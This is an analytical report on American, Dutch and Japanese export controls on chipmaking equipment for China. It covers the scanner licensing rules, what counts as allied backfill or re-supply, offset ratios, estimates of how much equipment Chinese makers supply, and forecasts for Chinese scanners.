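# Export controls on chipmaking equipment and allied re-supply of China

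## The machines, the suppliers and the export rules

Export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), the machines that make chips on silicon wafers, require companies to get a government licence before exporting certain machines, parts, software or know-how. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all have such controls. In practice they mainly target China, and their main purpose is to keep Chinese factories from producing the advanced chips that run artificial intelligence systems and modern weapons.

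American rules restrict more than Dutch and Japanese ones, so a Dutch or Japanese firm may sell some things in China that an American competitor may not. Allied re-supply means that firms in countries allied with the United States supply China with equipment, parts or services that a control is meant to withhold or that American firms may not sell. The term is easy to misuse because most allied sales to China never stopped. Whether a sale counts as re-supply depends on the machine, the factory that buys it and the date.

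### Making a chip, layer by layer

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds circuits on it one layer at a time. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch lithography company's annual report for 2025, describes the cycle, which repeats for each layer. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. A coating machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive layer, on top. A lithography machine, or scanner, then projects the circuit pattern through a mask onto the resist, and baking and developing fix the pattern. An etching machine uses reactive gases to cut away the unprotected material. An implanter may fire ions into the silicon to tune its electrical properties, and a last step strips off the remaining resist. Cleaning machines remove contamination along the way, while metrology and inspection machines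 check that layers line up and look for defects. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

Chipmaking machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A single machine costs from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million.

The expensive end of that range is lithography, where physics limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. The smallest feature equals k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process that cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion DUV scanner uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and prints through a layer of water, which raises the aperture to about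 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, and with an aperture of 0.33 its limit is about 10 nanometres. Only ASML sells EUV machines.

A fab without EUV can still print patterns finer than 36 nanometres by multi-patterning. It splits the dense pattern of one layer across two or more masks and prints them in turn, so that each set of lines falls in the gaps left by the one before. Each exposure stays within the scanner's limit, but the combined pattern is finer than the scanner could print in one exposure. Each extra exposure needs a mask and typically another round of coating, developing and etching, and a layer that takes three exposures needs scanner time for all three. The exposures also have to line up to within a nanometre or two, and misalignment ruins chips. ASML, which sells EUV machines, says that a single EUV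 exposure needs fewer masks and steps and improves yield, the share of chips that work.

Chinese fabs make their most advanced chips by multi-patterning with immersion DUV scanners, the best lithography tools China has been able to buy. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Chris McGuire (2025) said China could not yet make logic chips better than the 7-nanometre generation at scale. (Such names label a generation of technology and no longer measure any one feature.) McGuire worked on export controls in the White House and State Department and argues for tighter ones, but the technical point does not depend on his policy views. Multi-patterning also requires more etching and deposition, so it raises the value of the machines for those steps, which ASML does not make.

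### Five suppliers

Five companies hold an estimated 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected information from all five for its 2025 report *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American. Applied Materials sells most types of chipmaking equipment, but not lithography machines or tracks, which apply and develop photoresist. Lam Research is strongest in etching, deposition and cleaning. KLA makes process-control tools, which measure and inspect wafers. ASML, in the Netherlands, has about 83% of the lithography market. Its Japanese rivals, Canon and Nikon, mainly sell machines for making older generations of chips. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes tracks as well as etching, deposition and cleaning tools.

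Tokyo Electron therefore competes directly with Applied and Lam in several product lines, and could take an order that one of them had to refuse. But none of the three American toolmakers makes a machine that competes with ASML's scanners, so a Chinese fab that buys an ASML scanner is not replacing an American one. According to McGuire, the advanced tools of both ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on sophisticated parts that only American firms make. Washington bases its claim to regulate foreign machines on that dependence.

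### From the EUV refusal to the understanding of 2023

Export controls can be country-wide, restricting sales of an item to every buyer in China, or entity-based, restricting sales only to named buyers. The US Entity List, for example, names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to ship to. Governments once agreed most controls on chipmaking equipment through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states. The group works by consensus and includes Russia, so there is little room for new controls, as IAPS notes. Recent controls are therefore largely national rules that allies try to coordinate.

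In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government not to allow exports of EUV machines to anyone in China. No deliveries had been under way, although some accounts describe the decision as a halt. XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters report on a broker's website, states that the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship EUV tools to Chinese customers.

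In 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, on the Entity List. McGuire credits the listing with setting back SMIC's technology and expansion. The House committee stresses that the listing came with a permissive licensing policy, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, kept granting licences to supply SMIC. The two accounts are compatible, since a listing can slow a company without cutting it off. Because BIS can license such sales, a sale to a listed company is not by itself evidence that anyone broke a rule.

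The American rules of October 7, 2022 went from naming companies to controlling technology. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes two tiers:

- **Advanced-node equipment.** BIS listed 11 types of machine that serve only to make advanced chips and required a licence to sell them to any buyer in China. For Chinese-owned companies it presumes denial, which amounts to a ban. For foreign-owned factories in China it decides case by case.
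- **Node-agnostic equipment.** A longer list of machines can make old and new chips alike. American firms need a licence for these only if the factory makes chips beyond set thresholds: logic at 16/14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND memory with 128 or more layers. For a factory past the threshold, BIS presumes denial for every machine.

SMIC, for example, lost access to both tiers of American tools for its 14-nanometre plants but could still buy node-agnostic tools for its 28-nanometre plants. The same restrictions apply to components and expert help. American citizens and companies may not service equipment at advanced Chinese plants, and McGuire reports that all US firms stopped on-site and remote maintenance there.

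The United States had acted alone. According to CSIS, China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines by itself, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In late January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached a deal, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding". Sources with knowledge of it told CSIS that it restricted advanced lithography exports and included a promise to prevent backfill, in which an allied firm makes a sale that an American competitor is barred from making. The governments did not publish a text, so outsiders trying to judge allied conduct can compare a sale with the published rules but not with the promise.

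Japan's rule took effect on July 23, 2023. It requires export licences for 23 kinds of equipment, including lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools. Like the Dutch rule, it does not name China.

### Which Dutch scanners, and since when

There are conflicting accounts of the Dutch export controls. Euronews (2024) described the September 2024 change as further restrictions on ASML, while ASML called it technical. More than a year later, McGuire still described the immersion scanners China was stockpiling as open to export under Dutch rules. Most of these conflicts can be resolved using the Dutch government gazette, the *Staatscourant*, and ASML's statements.

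The first order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), took effect on September 1, 2023. It requires a licence for scanners that meet two criteria. The first is the ability to print features of 45 nanometres or less, calculated with the formula above and a k₁ of 0.25. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres, this requires an aperture of at least 1.07. No lens working in air can exceed 1, so only immersion machines meet this criterion at that wavelength. The second is an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the accuracy with which a scanner aligns a new pattern on one it printed earlier. Multi-patterning depends on this accuracy, so the order in effect ranks scanners by their usefulness for it.

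ASML confirmed that the order covered the Twinscan NXT:2000i and later models, as van Gerven reported in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*. The order also covered certain deposition tools, so it affected ASM, a smaller Dutch equipment maker.

Deliveries continued after that September. ASML held a licence to ship two of the newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, during 2023. In its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated January 1, ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of that licence, which affected a small number of customers in China. ASML had already warned Chinese buyers not to expect such machines from 2024, according to the Reuters report.

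On October 17, 2023, the United States restricted the older, less precise NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i on its own authority, on the ground that they contained American parts. The restriction applied only to a limited number of advanced factories. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty. The Netherlands then took the licensing back. Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), in force from September 7, 2024, added scanners with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) identifies the two models and explains that the company would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to ship them.

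By September 2024 every immersion scanner that ASML named in these statements needed a Dutch licence, but McGuire is right that many could still go to China, because the government could grant those licences. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) said that officials would judge applications case by case and that the measure was not an export ban. The measure applies to all destinations outside the European Union, and the government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) had called the original order country-neutral. In practice, as the House committee also describes, the newer scanners are off limits to China as a whole and the 1970i and 1980i only to particular fabs.

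The gazette does not show how many machines this involves. The ministry expected the 2024 extension to bring nine licence applications at the start and five a year afterwards. But ASML's 2023 licence covered two models and evidently several customers, so a few licences can cover many scanners.

Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), in force from April 1, 2025, added metrology and inspection systems, more deposition and cleaning tools, and software that optimises DUV masks. It also covered upgrades that raise a controlled scanner's output by as little as 1%, which matters for machines already in Chinese fabs. Staatscourant's *intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025) recorded the transfer of the most precise immersion scanners to the European Union's common control list, effective November 15, 2025.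 Scanners with overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres stayed under national control. The Dutch government could therefore relax the controls on the 1980i by itself, but not those on the 2000i.

### The American rule of December 2024 and the affiliates rule

The United States had meanwhile found that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers could sell certain equipment to some Chinese fabs on the Entity List without a licence, even where the parent company could not. On December 2, 2024, BIS responded with new versions of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends American licensing to foreign-made goods that are produced with US technology or contain products of it. As McGuire explains, the new versions cover advanced tools for any buyer in China and all tools for designated advanced fabs. A tool is covered if it contains any American content or a chip made with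 American equipment. Since every modern tool contains chips and nobody makes advanced chips without American technology, the rule would cover practically every chipmaking machine in the world.

BIS exempted goods from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from the rule. The exemption applies to countries, not companies, although Euronews presented it as one for ASML and Tokyo Electron. On the day of the rule, ASML (2024) noted that BIS had added more Chinese factories to its restrictions, and that immersion DUV exports to those sites could suffer if the Dutch authorities reached a similar security assessment. Until the Dutch government agreed, the American designation did not bind ASML's exports from the Netherlands. McGuire wants the American government to suspend the exemption until allies match its controls. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would also press allies to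 match them. Quell (2026) reported the Dutch trade minister's objections to the bill in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

A listed company can also get around entity-based controls by buying through a subsidiary that is not on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap on September 29, 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly (summarized by the law firm Skadden in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). Six weeks later, on November 10, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, so the rule is not in force as of early December 2026.

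A good deal of Chinese capacity is outside the Entity List. McGuire names newer SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, several plants tied to Huawei, and the memory maker CXMT. Some of these may still fall under the control on advanced production, but to apply it the seller or BIS has to establish what the factory makes, and BIS needs Chinese permission to inspect it.

### The three regimes compared

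The table gives the rules for sales to a Chinese-owned fab. The last column, on Japan, is less detailed than the others because it relies on McGuire, who describes the Dutch and Japanese rules together.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country-wide tool bans** | Licence for advanced-node tools to any buyer in China, with denial presumed for Chinese-owned fabs | No EUV exports to China; licence, case by case, for listed scanners and other tools to all destinations outside the EU | Licence for 23 kinds of equipment; McGuire considers allied country-wide controls aligned with American ones |
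| **Sales to advanced factories** | Licence for every tool, advanced or not, with denial presumed | Limits on some additional advanced tools; most other tools remain open | Limits on some additional advanced tools; most other tools remain open |
| **Servicing** | US persons may not service any equipment at advanced fabs | No general ban; licence for controlled parts, software and technology | No general ban |
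| **Components** | Controls on specially designed parts for advanced tools; Entity List blocks shipments to most Chinese toolmakers | Controls on specially designed parts for listed tools; no special limits on Chinese toolmakers | Controls on specially designed parts for controlled tools; no special limits on Chinese toolmakers |

The rules differ most in the second row. One example is an ordinary etching machine that can make chips of many generations. Lam may sell it to a Chinese fab that makes only 28-nanometre chips, if no listing prevents the sale, and so may Tokyo Electron. If the fab makes 14-nanometre chips, Lam may not sell it the machine, but Tokyo Electron generally still may.

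The servicing row needs a qualification that McGuire leaves out when he writes that allies largely do not restrict servicing. No Dutch rule stops an ASML engineer from visiting a Chinese fab, but since 2023 the Dutch orders have covered specially designed parts, and software and technology for the use of controlled scanners. Euronews reported that ASML needs a Dutch licence to provide spare parts and software. ASML also has to keep its American staff away from some of this work, because the US limits on support apply to them even when the machine is Dutch.

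### Four things that "re-supply" can mean

A report that allied equipment is reaching Chinese fabs may describe any of four situations, and each calls for different evidence.

Most of the trade consists of sales that were always legal: tools for mature chips, older kinds of scanner, and service on machines that no rule covers. A rise in these sales may matter a great deal for Chinese output, but it reflects demand or the limits of the rules. Calling it "re-supply" is misleading because the sales never stopped.

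**Backfill** is a sale that an allied firm gains because an American firm lost the right to make it. The allied firm may already have been a supplier. If Tokyo Electron had sold to the same fab for years, only the orders it gained from the American exit would count. McGuire counts the growth of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from buyers closed to American firms as backfill, but this is too broad because ASML's scanners have no American competitor. Whether a sale counts also depends on its date. American firms could often have sold in 2023 to a fab that joined the Entity List in December 2024, and until that month American firms' overseas subsidiaries could sometimes supply even a listed fab.

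**Prohibited supply** is any transaction that a rule forbids. It may involve a false end user, a middleman, or a machine that one Chinese company passes to another, and the original seller may not know about it. IAPS describes networks of affiliated companies through which Huawei has obtained immersion scanners. Not all such purchases are illegal. While BIS keeps the affiliates rule suspended, a buyer is not restricted solely because a listed company owns most of it, although passing the machine on to that parent may break the law.

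Only **resumption** presupposes that an allied government's own rules stopped allied sales. The clearest candidates are the NXT:2000i and its successors, above all the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which ASML shipped to China in 2023 before the Dutch government withdrew part of ASML's licence. If the Dutch government granted new licences to sell these machines to Chinese customers, that would be resumption. The term would not cover an NXT:1980i sold to a mature-node fab under a routine Dutch licence, or a first EUV machine for China, since ASML never delivered one there.

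## Who could fill a gap left by a controlled supplier

When a government stops a company from selling a machine to a Chinese fab, the fab can buy from a competitor in an allied country, buy from a Chinese maker, or go without. The allied competitor can fill the order only if it makes a comparable machine, has spare capacity, and does not depend on American parts that the US government could block. A Chinese maker has to meet the same conditions, and it already cannot get most American parts.

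For some years, an American company could also keep the order by shipping from a factory abroad. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen compared the equipment revenue that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned in China with the value of such equipment exported there from the United States. Revenue was 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, as the companies shipped more from factories abroad. Industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. A fall in American exports is therefore a poor measure of the sales to China that the controls prevented.

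### The offset ratio

The offset ratio is replacement sales divided by withheld sales. A ratio of 0 means nobody replaces the missing machines, and a ratio of 1 means rivals replace them all. No company's accounts show replacement sales or withheld sales, because both depend on what would have happened without the control.

The numbers below are invented. They show sales of etching machines, in millions of dollars, to a group of Chinese fabs that lose access to American suppliers.

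| Sellers | Year before the control | Next year, expected without it | Next year, actual | Actual minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | 800 | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Allied firms | 400 | 500 | 800 | +300 |
| Chinese makers | 100 | 150 | 300 | +150 |

American firms withhold $1,000 million of sales and rivals replace $450 million, so the offset ratio is 0.45. Allied backfill accounts for 0.30 of that and Chinese makers for 0.15. The fabs go without the other $550 million of machines. Comparing only the two years' actual sales would show rivals gaining $600 million and American firms losing $800 million, a ratio of 0.75. That ratio is too high because the comparison ignores growth that would have happened without the control.

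A ratio in dollars can also misstate the effect on chip output. Suppose a Chinese etcher costs 60% as much as an American one and processes 80% as many wafers. The extra $150 million then buys as much capacity as $200 million of American machines, and the ratio measured by capacity rises to 0.50. An average across machine types can mislead in the other direction, since a fab needs every type and cannot expand without scanners even if it can replace all of its etchers.

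A fab needs 6 to 18 months to qualify a replacement tool, according to Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply?*, a trade-press article, so the ratio should be low in the first year even where good substitutes exist. Stockpiling complicates the ratio's denominator, because some of the sales that seem to be lost after a control were made before it. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM both told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were still absorbing earlier purchases, and Allen infers that many machines were still waiting to be installed.

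### Which machines have a substitute

A fab that loses access to American cleaning tools can buy replacements from the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and SCREEN or from Chinese makers. Analysts cited in *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, estimated that China meets roughly half of its own needs in cleaning and photoresist removal, which Japanese firms used to dominate. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that China had drawn level with Japan in the market for dry stripping tools, which remove photoresist. Japanese suppliers of these tools may lose more to Chinese competitors than they gain from an American withdrawal.

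Etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes with Lam and Applied, offer the most room for backfill, but Chinese makers are also advancing. Between 2019 and 2024, according to CSET, their share of the world market rose from 2% to 7% in deposition and by eight percentage points in dry etching. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar and two co-authors for CSIS, puts Chinese makers' share of their home market at 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, and attributes the gains mainly to mature chips. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, is also working on more advanced chips. Reuters' sources said it had installed etchers on a 14-nanometre line and was testing them on SMIC's 7-nanometre line, though such testing is still some way from steady use.

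There is less evidence of Chinese progress in inspection and measurement, KLA's speciality. *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, from CSET's data project ETO, lists polishing, dry etching and cleaning, and deposition as the areas of notable Chinese gains in chip fabrication. Some Japanese firms, such as Hitachi High-Tech, sell measuring tools, but a fab that loses KLA probably has fewer alternative suppliers than one that loses Lam.

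ASML is the lithography supplier whose absence would leave a gap. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* cites 2024 market shares for immersion DUV scanners of 98.7% for ASML and 1.3% for Nikon. Nikon would need a Japanese licence to replace ASML. SMEE, the oldest Chinese scanner maker, had reached only 4% of the market for i-line machines, an older type that uses 365-nanometre light. If the Dutch government stopped all immersion sales to China, the offset ratio would start close to zero.

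#### American parts and spare output

A supplier with a suitable machine cannot fill a gap if Washington can stop the machine's production. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* lists factories in the United States for both ASML and Tokyo Electron. A factory's location is weak evidence of whether a company could manage without it, but ASML would struggle because its light sources are made by Cymer, a Californian company it bought in 2013. There is less public evidence on Tokyo Electron. McGuire maintains that its advanced tools also rely on American parts, but that doesn't settle whether it could redesign simpler tools to avoid them. Chinese toolmakers have lost access to most American parts but can still buy many Dutch and Japanese ones.

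A worldwide shortage of chipmaking tools in 2026 was one reason Chinese fabs turned to domestic toolmakers, according to 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. An allied company whose factory is already full cannot quickly replace a controlled supplier's machines, so a Chinese company may get the order even where the allied machine is better.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* stresses that allied firms have an advantage over American ones because they may still service tools in advanced Chinese fabs. A mature fab that plans to move to more advanced chips therefore has a reason to buy from Tokyo Electron even when Lam is free to sell to it. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers were asking suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to remove US citizens from their supply chains. If Tokyo Electron wins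 such an order, American firms lose business, but the sale does not count as backfill because no control blocked an American firm from making it.

### The incentive to break ranks

An allied government that considered only its own interest would allow a sale to China if

P(China) − P(elsewhere) > s × H + E.

P(China) is the profit from the sale, and P(elsewhere) is what the company would earn by selling the same machine to someone else. H is the harm the sale does to the whole alliance's security, s is the selling country's share of that harm, and E is the expected cost of American retaliation.

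A small country that sells to China gets the whole profit but bears only part of the harm. An American withdrawal makes the sale more tempting, because the remaining seller has less competition and can charge more. The sale also does less additional harm if another supplier would make it anyway, so each ally that expects the others to sell has less reason to hold back. Joint embargoes tend to break down for this reason unless someone can punish the countries that break them.

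The Western allies faced the same problem during the Cold War. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was formed in 1949 and included most NATO countries and Japan. It kept common lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc without each other's consent. It was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. Members enforced the lists through their own laws, some more strictly than others.

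Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computer controls. The companies obtained export permission by describing the equipment as simpler than it was. The deal was worth about $17 million. American officials believed the alliance had lost a naval advantage worth far more, but analysts have disputed how much the machines helped, since Soviet submarines had already begun to get quieter. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred their parent companies from US government contracts.

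The case shows how two firms' modest profits can outweigh a shared interest, but it is an imperfect precedent for Tokyo Electron's sales to advanced Chinese fabs. Toshiba Machine broke a rule that Japan had agreed to and lied about it, so its sale counts as prohibited supply, whereas Japan permits most of Tokyo Electron's sales. The American response is the closer parallel, because Washington raised E by threatening the companies' access to the American market, and the MATCH Act and the foreign direct product rule would raise it by threatening access to American technology.

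### When the machine has another buyer

Conditions in 2026 favor keeping to the controls, because suppliers are likely to find other buyers for equipment they don't sell to China. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) reports that export controls are reducing ASML's China revenue while strong demand keeps its orders secure. If a company can sell every scanner it builds, refusing a Chinese customer mostly means selling that scanner to someone else.

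Allen made a broader version of this argument with data up to 2024. Allen argues that controls changed who bought which tools but did not eliminate demand for equipment. Advanced tools that China could not buy went to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, while China bought more tools for older chips. Allen quotes ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who told investors in July 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on global wafer demand: "We don't have a specific China element in our models."

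Allen's revenue data show that the largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers grew faster in China than elsewhere, both before and after the controls. Allen attributes this to stockpiling by Chinese buyers. Stockpiling brings sales forward from later years and can hide a loss of demand for as long as it lasts, so the data cannot establish that demand moved.

Dassen's model also assumes that if one country cannot make a chip, another will. This is reasonable for phone chips but less so for the AI chips that the United States restricts, because it keeps advanced tools from Chinese fabs and advanced chips from Chinese buyers. If SMIC cannot make a processor for Huawei, a Taiwanese fab may not be allowed to make it either, and then no one orders the equipment it would require.

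Older models are harder to redirect to buyers outside China than newer ones. Allen notes that companies elsewhere hesitate to invest in mature chips because they fear Chinese overcapacity, which is why many tools for those chips go to China. ASML might use the factory space and lenses of a refused NXT:1980i for a scanner that a Taiwanese or Korean customer wants, but it could not count on selling the 1980i itself. It also could not sell service for machines in China to customers elsewhere.

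The argument is strongest over a year or two of shortage. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* puts China's share of ASML's sales at 42% in the third quarter of 2025. ASML expects that share to be about 20% in 2026 and has still forecast total sales of €36–40 billion for the year. But a shortage is temporary, and it does not protect ASML from a Chinese rival that grows in a market ASML has left.

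### How much Chinese toolmakers supply

Estimates of the localization rate, the share of equipment in China that Chinese makers supply, differ by a factor of more than three. The last two rows are secondhand figures from JW Insights, a Chinese research firm.

| Localization rate | Year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 2023 | Value of equipment bought by all customers operating in China (CSIS) |
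| 15% | Around 2023 | Chinese makers' share of the home market (Bernstein, cited by CSIS) |
| 23% | 2025 | Value of new equipment bought by Chinese companies that year |
| 35% | 2025 | Number of machines installed in fabs in China, up from 25% a year earlier |

Allen cites both the 9.6% and 15% figures without reconciling them. Part of the gap may come from which buyers are counted. CSIS counted every customer operating in China, including foreign companies such as Samsung that run fabs there and mostly buy foreign tools. Leaving them out would raise the estimate. Analysts also have to decide which products to include. Industry sources told Allen that battery and solar equipment brought in about 18% of Naura's revenue. Huawei's equipment affiliates publish no accounts.

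The 23% and 35% figures differ mainly because the first measures money and the second counts machines. Chinese makers mostly sell cheaper types of equipment, while a single immersion scanner costs close to $90 million. If new purchases had the same mix as the installed machines (35 Chinese for every 65 foreign), an average Chinese price about 55% of the average foreign price would explain the whole difference.

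The jump in the Chinese share of installed machines from 25% to 35% in one year is harder to believe. If the total number of machines in Chinese fabs grew by a quarter and none were retired, three out of four new machines would have to be Chinese for the share to rise that much. But if Chinese machines made up 75% of new purchases by number and only 23% by value, each would cost about a tenth as much as a foreign one. Either the total grew far faster, JW Insights counted many small machines, or the two figures cover different equipment, so the purchase figure is the safer guide.

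Shivakumar's CSIS paper states that Chinese makers had 10–15% of the market before the controls and that their share then "surged from 25 percent to 35 percent" between 2024 and 2025. The last two percentages match JW Insights' count of installed machines. If they come from there, the paper compares a share of sales with a share of machines and overstates the rise. Measured by purchases, the share rose from between 9.6% and 15% in 2023 to 23% in 2025. Even these figures may slightly overstate the Chinese makers' gains, because heavy stockpiling of foreign tools held their share down in 2023 and because JW Insights counts only Chinese buyers.

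#### The reported 50% rule

Part of the growth comes from an unpublished government rule. Three people told Reuters in December 2025 that the authorities now require chipmakers seeking approval to build or expand a fab to show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they allow exceptions where supplies are tight and ask for less on advanced lines, for which Chinese makers do not yet offer all the equipment.

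A 50% rule is compatible with a 23% purchase share. The rule applies to new capacity, officials had been enforcing it for only months, and advanced lines, which need the most expensive tools, have more freedom. If the target counts machines rather than spending, a fab could also meet it while spending most of its money abroad. Reuters did not specify how officials count.

The rule takes orders away from Japanese and Dutch firms that could legally fill them. It also makes the offset ratio harder to estimate. When Naura sells an etcher to a mature fab that US controls allowed Lam to supply, the sale may look like a replacement for a machine Washington withheld, even though Beijing's rule prevented the purchase from Lam.

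### Chinese scanners

In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had begun making immersion DUV scanners. According to the story, which The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), Aishengna took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and its first customers were to include SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. The next day DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five and that fabs were testing them.

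Delivering a DUV machine is an early step towards filling the gap. Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, quotes the technology consultant Paul Triolo on how hard it is to build such machines to run around the clock for a year. JP Morgan's analysts likewise stressed yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. SMEE built a prototype of a 90-nanometre scanner in 2011 and has barely sold any since, which supports this caution. The planned volumes are also small. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, so even 20 machines as good as ASML's would replace fewer than half of one year's imports.

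Published forecasts for Chinese scanners cover different milestones. UBS expects China to manufacture immersion machines in high volume within two to five years. AI Futures Project, writing shortly before the Aishengna news, considered a harder milestone, large-scale commercial use of Chinese scanners that can make 7-nanometre chips, and put the starting point for any forecast of it in the mid-2030s.

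It compares China's progress with ASML's and judges Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to sell the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7-nanometre chips, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took eleven to produce such chips in volume. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives a forecast of 2033 to 2036. A second calculation, based on how long the whole industry took, gives 2032 to 2038. Both forecasts could therefore be right, with Chinese scanners for 28-nanometre chips common by about 2030 and scanners for 7-nanometre chips several years later. TNW conflates the two when it suggests that Europe's licensing power over immersion scanners will soon expire. The Dutch licences cover machines good enough for 7-nanometre work, which the first Chinese models are unlikely to replace.

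The estimate is based on a single case, ASML's history, and misplacing the prototype in that history by three years shifts the estimate by three years. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, can take ASML machines apart, and have hired former ASML staff. AI could speed up the software and simulation, though many problems will still need tests on real wafers. But China's lens and light source suppliers have far less experience than ASML's, and its fabs have less practice developing new tools with a supplier.

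A Chinese EUV machine is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project had built a prototype, partly from components of old ASML machines, and that the prototype produced EUV light but had not made working chips. AI Futures Project calculates that commercial use will come between 2037 and 2044, and UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative within a decade.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

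ASML argues that controls backfire, which it has an obvious interest in doing. In October 2026, ASML's Dassen told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), a Reuters-based article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Allen's reply to such arguments is that China decided to replace foreign tools long before anyone restricted them. A 2006 Chinese government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The 2015 roadmap for the "Made in China 2025" programme set equipment targets, including making immersion scanners domestically before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls,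 though growth has slowed since 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without being pushed by American controls.

This is good evidence of what the government wanted. Shivakumar and colleagues, in a later CSIS paper, focus mostly on the fabs. Beijing had pressed chipmakers for years to buy Chinese tools, but they had largely declined because foreign ones worked better. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and gave domestic firms little chance until the 2023 restrictions left it no choice. Toolmakers improve their machines by running them in working fabs, so even a well-funded supplier can be held back if fabs are reluctant to buy from it.

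Allen accepts part of this. The American ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 alarmed Chinese leaders, and in 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work removing American technology, before any significant control applied to YMTC. But Allen argues that wanting to replace foreign tools is different from being able to. The controls of 2022 and 2023 strengthened an already strong motive, but they also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and experts.

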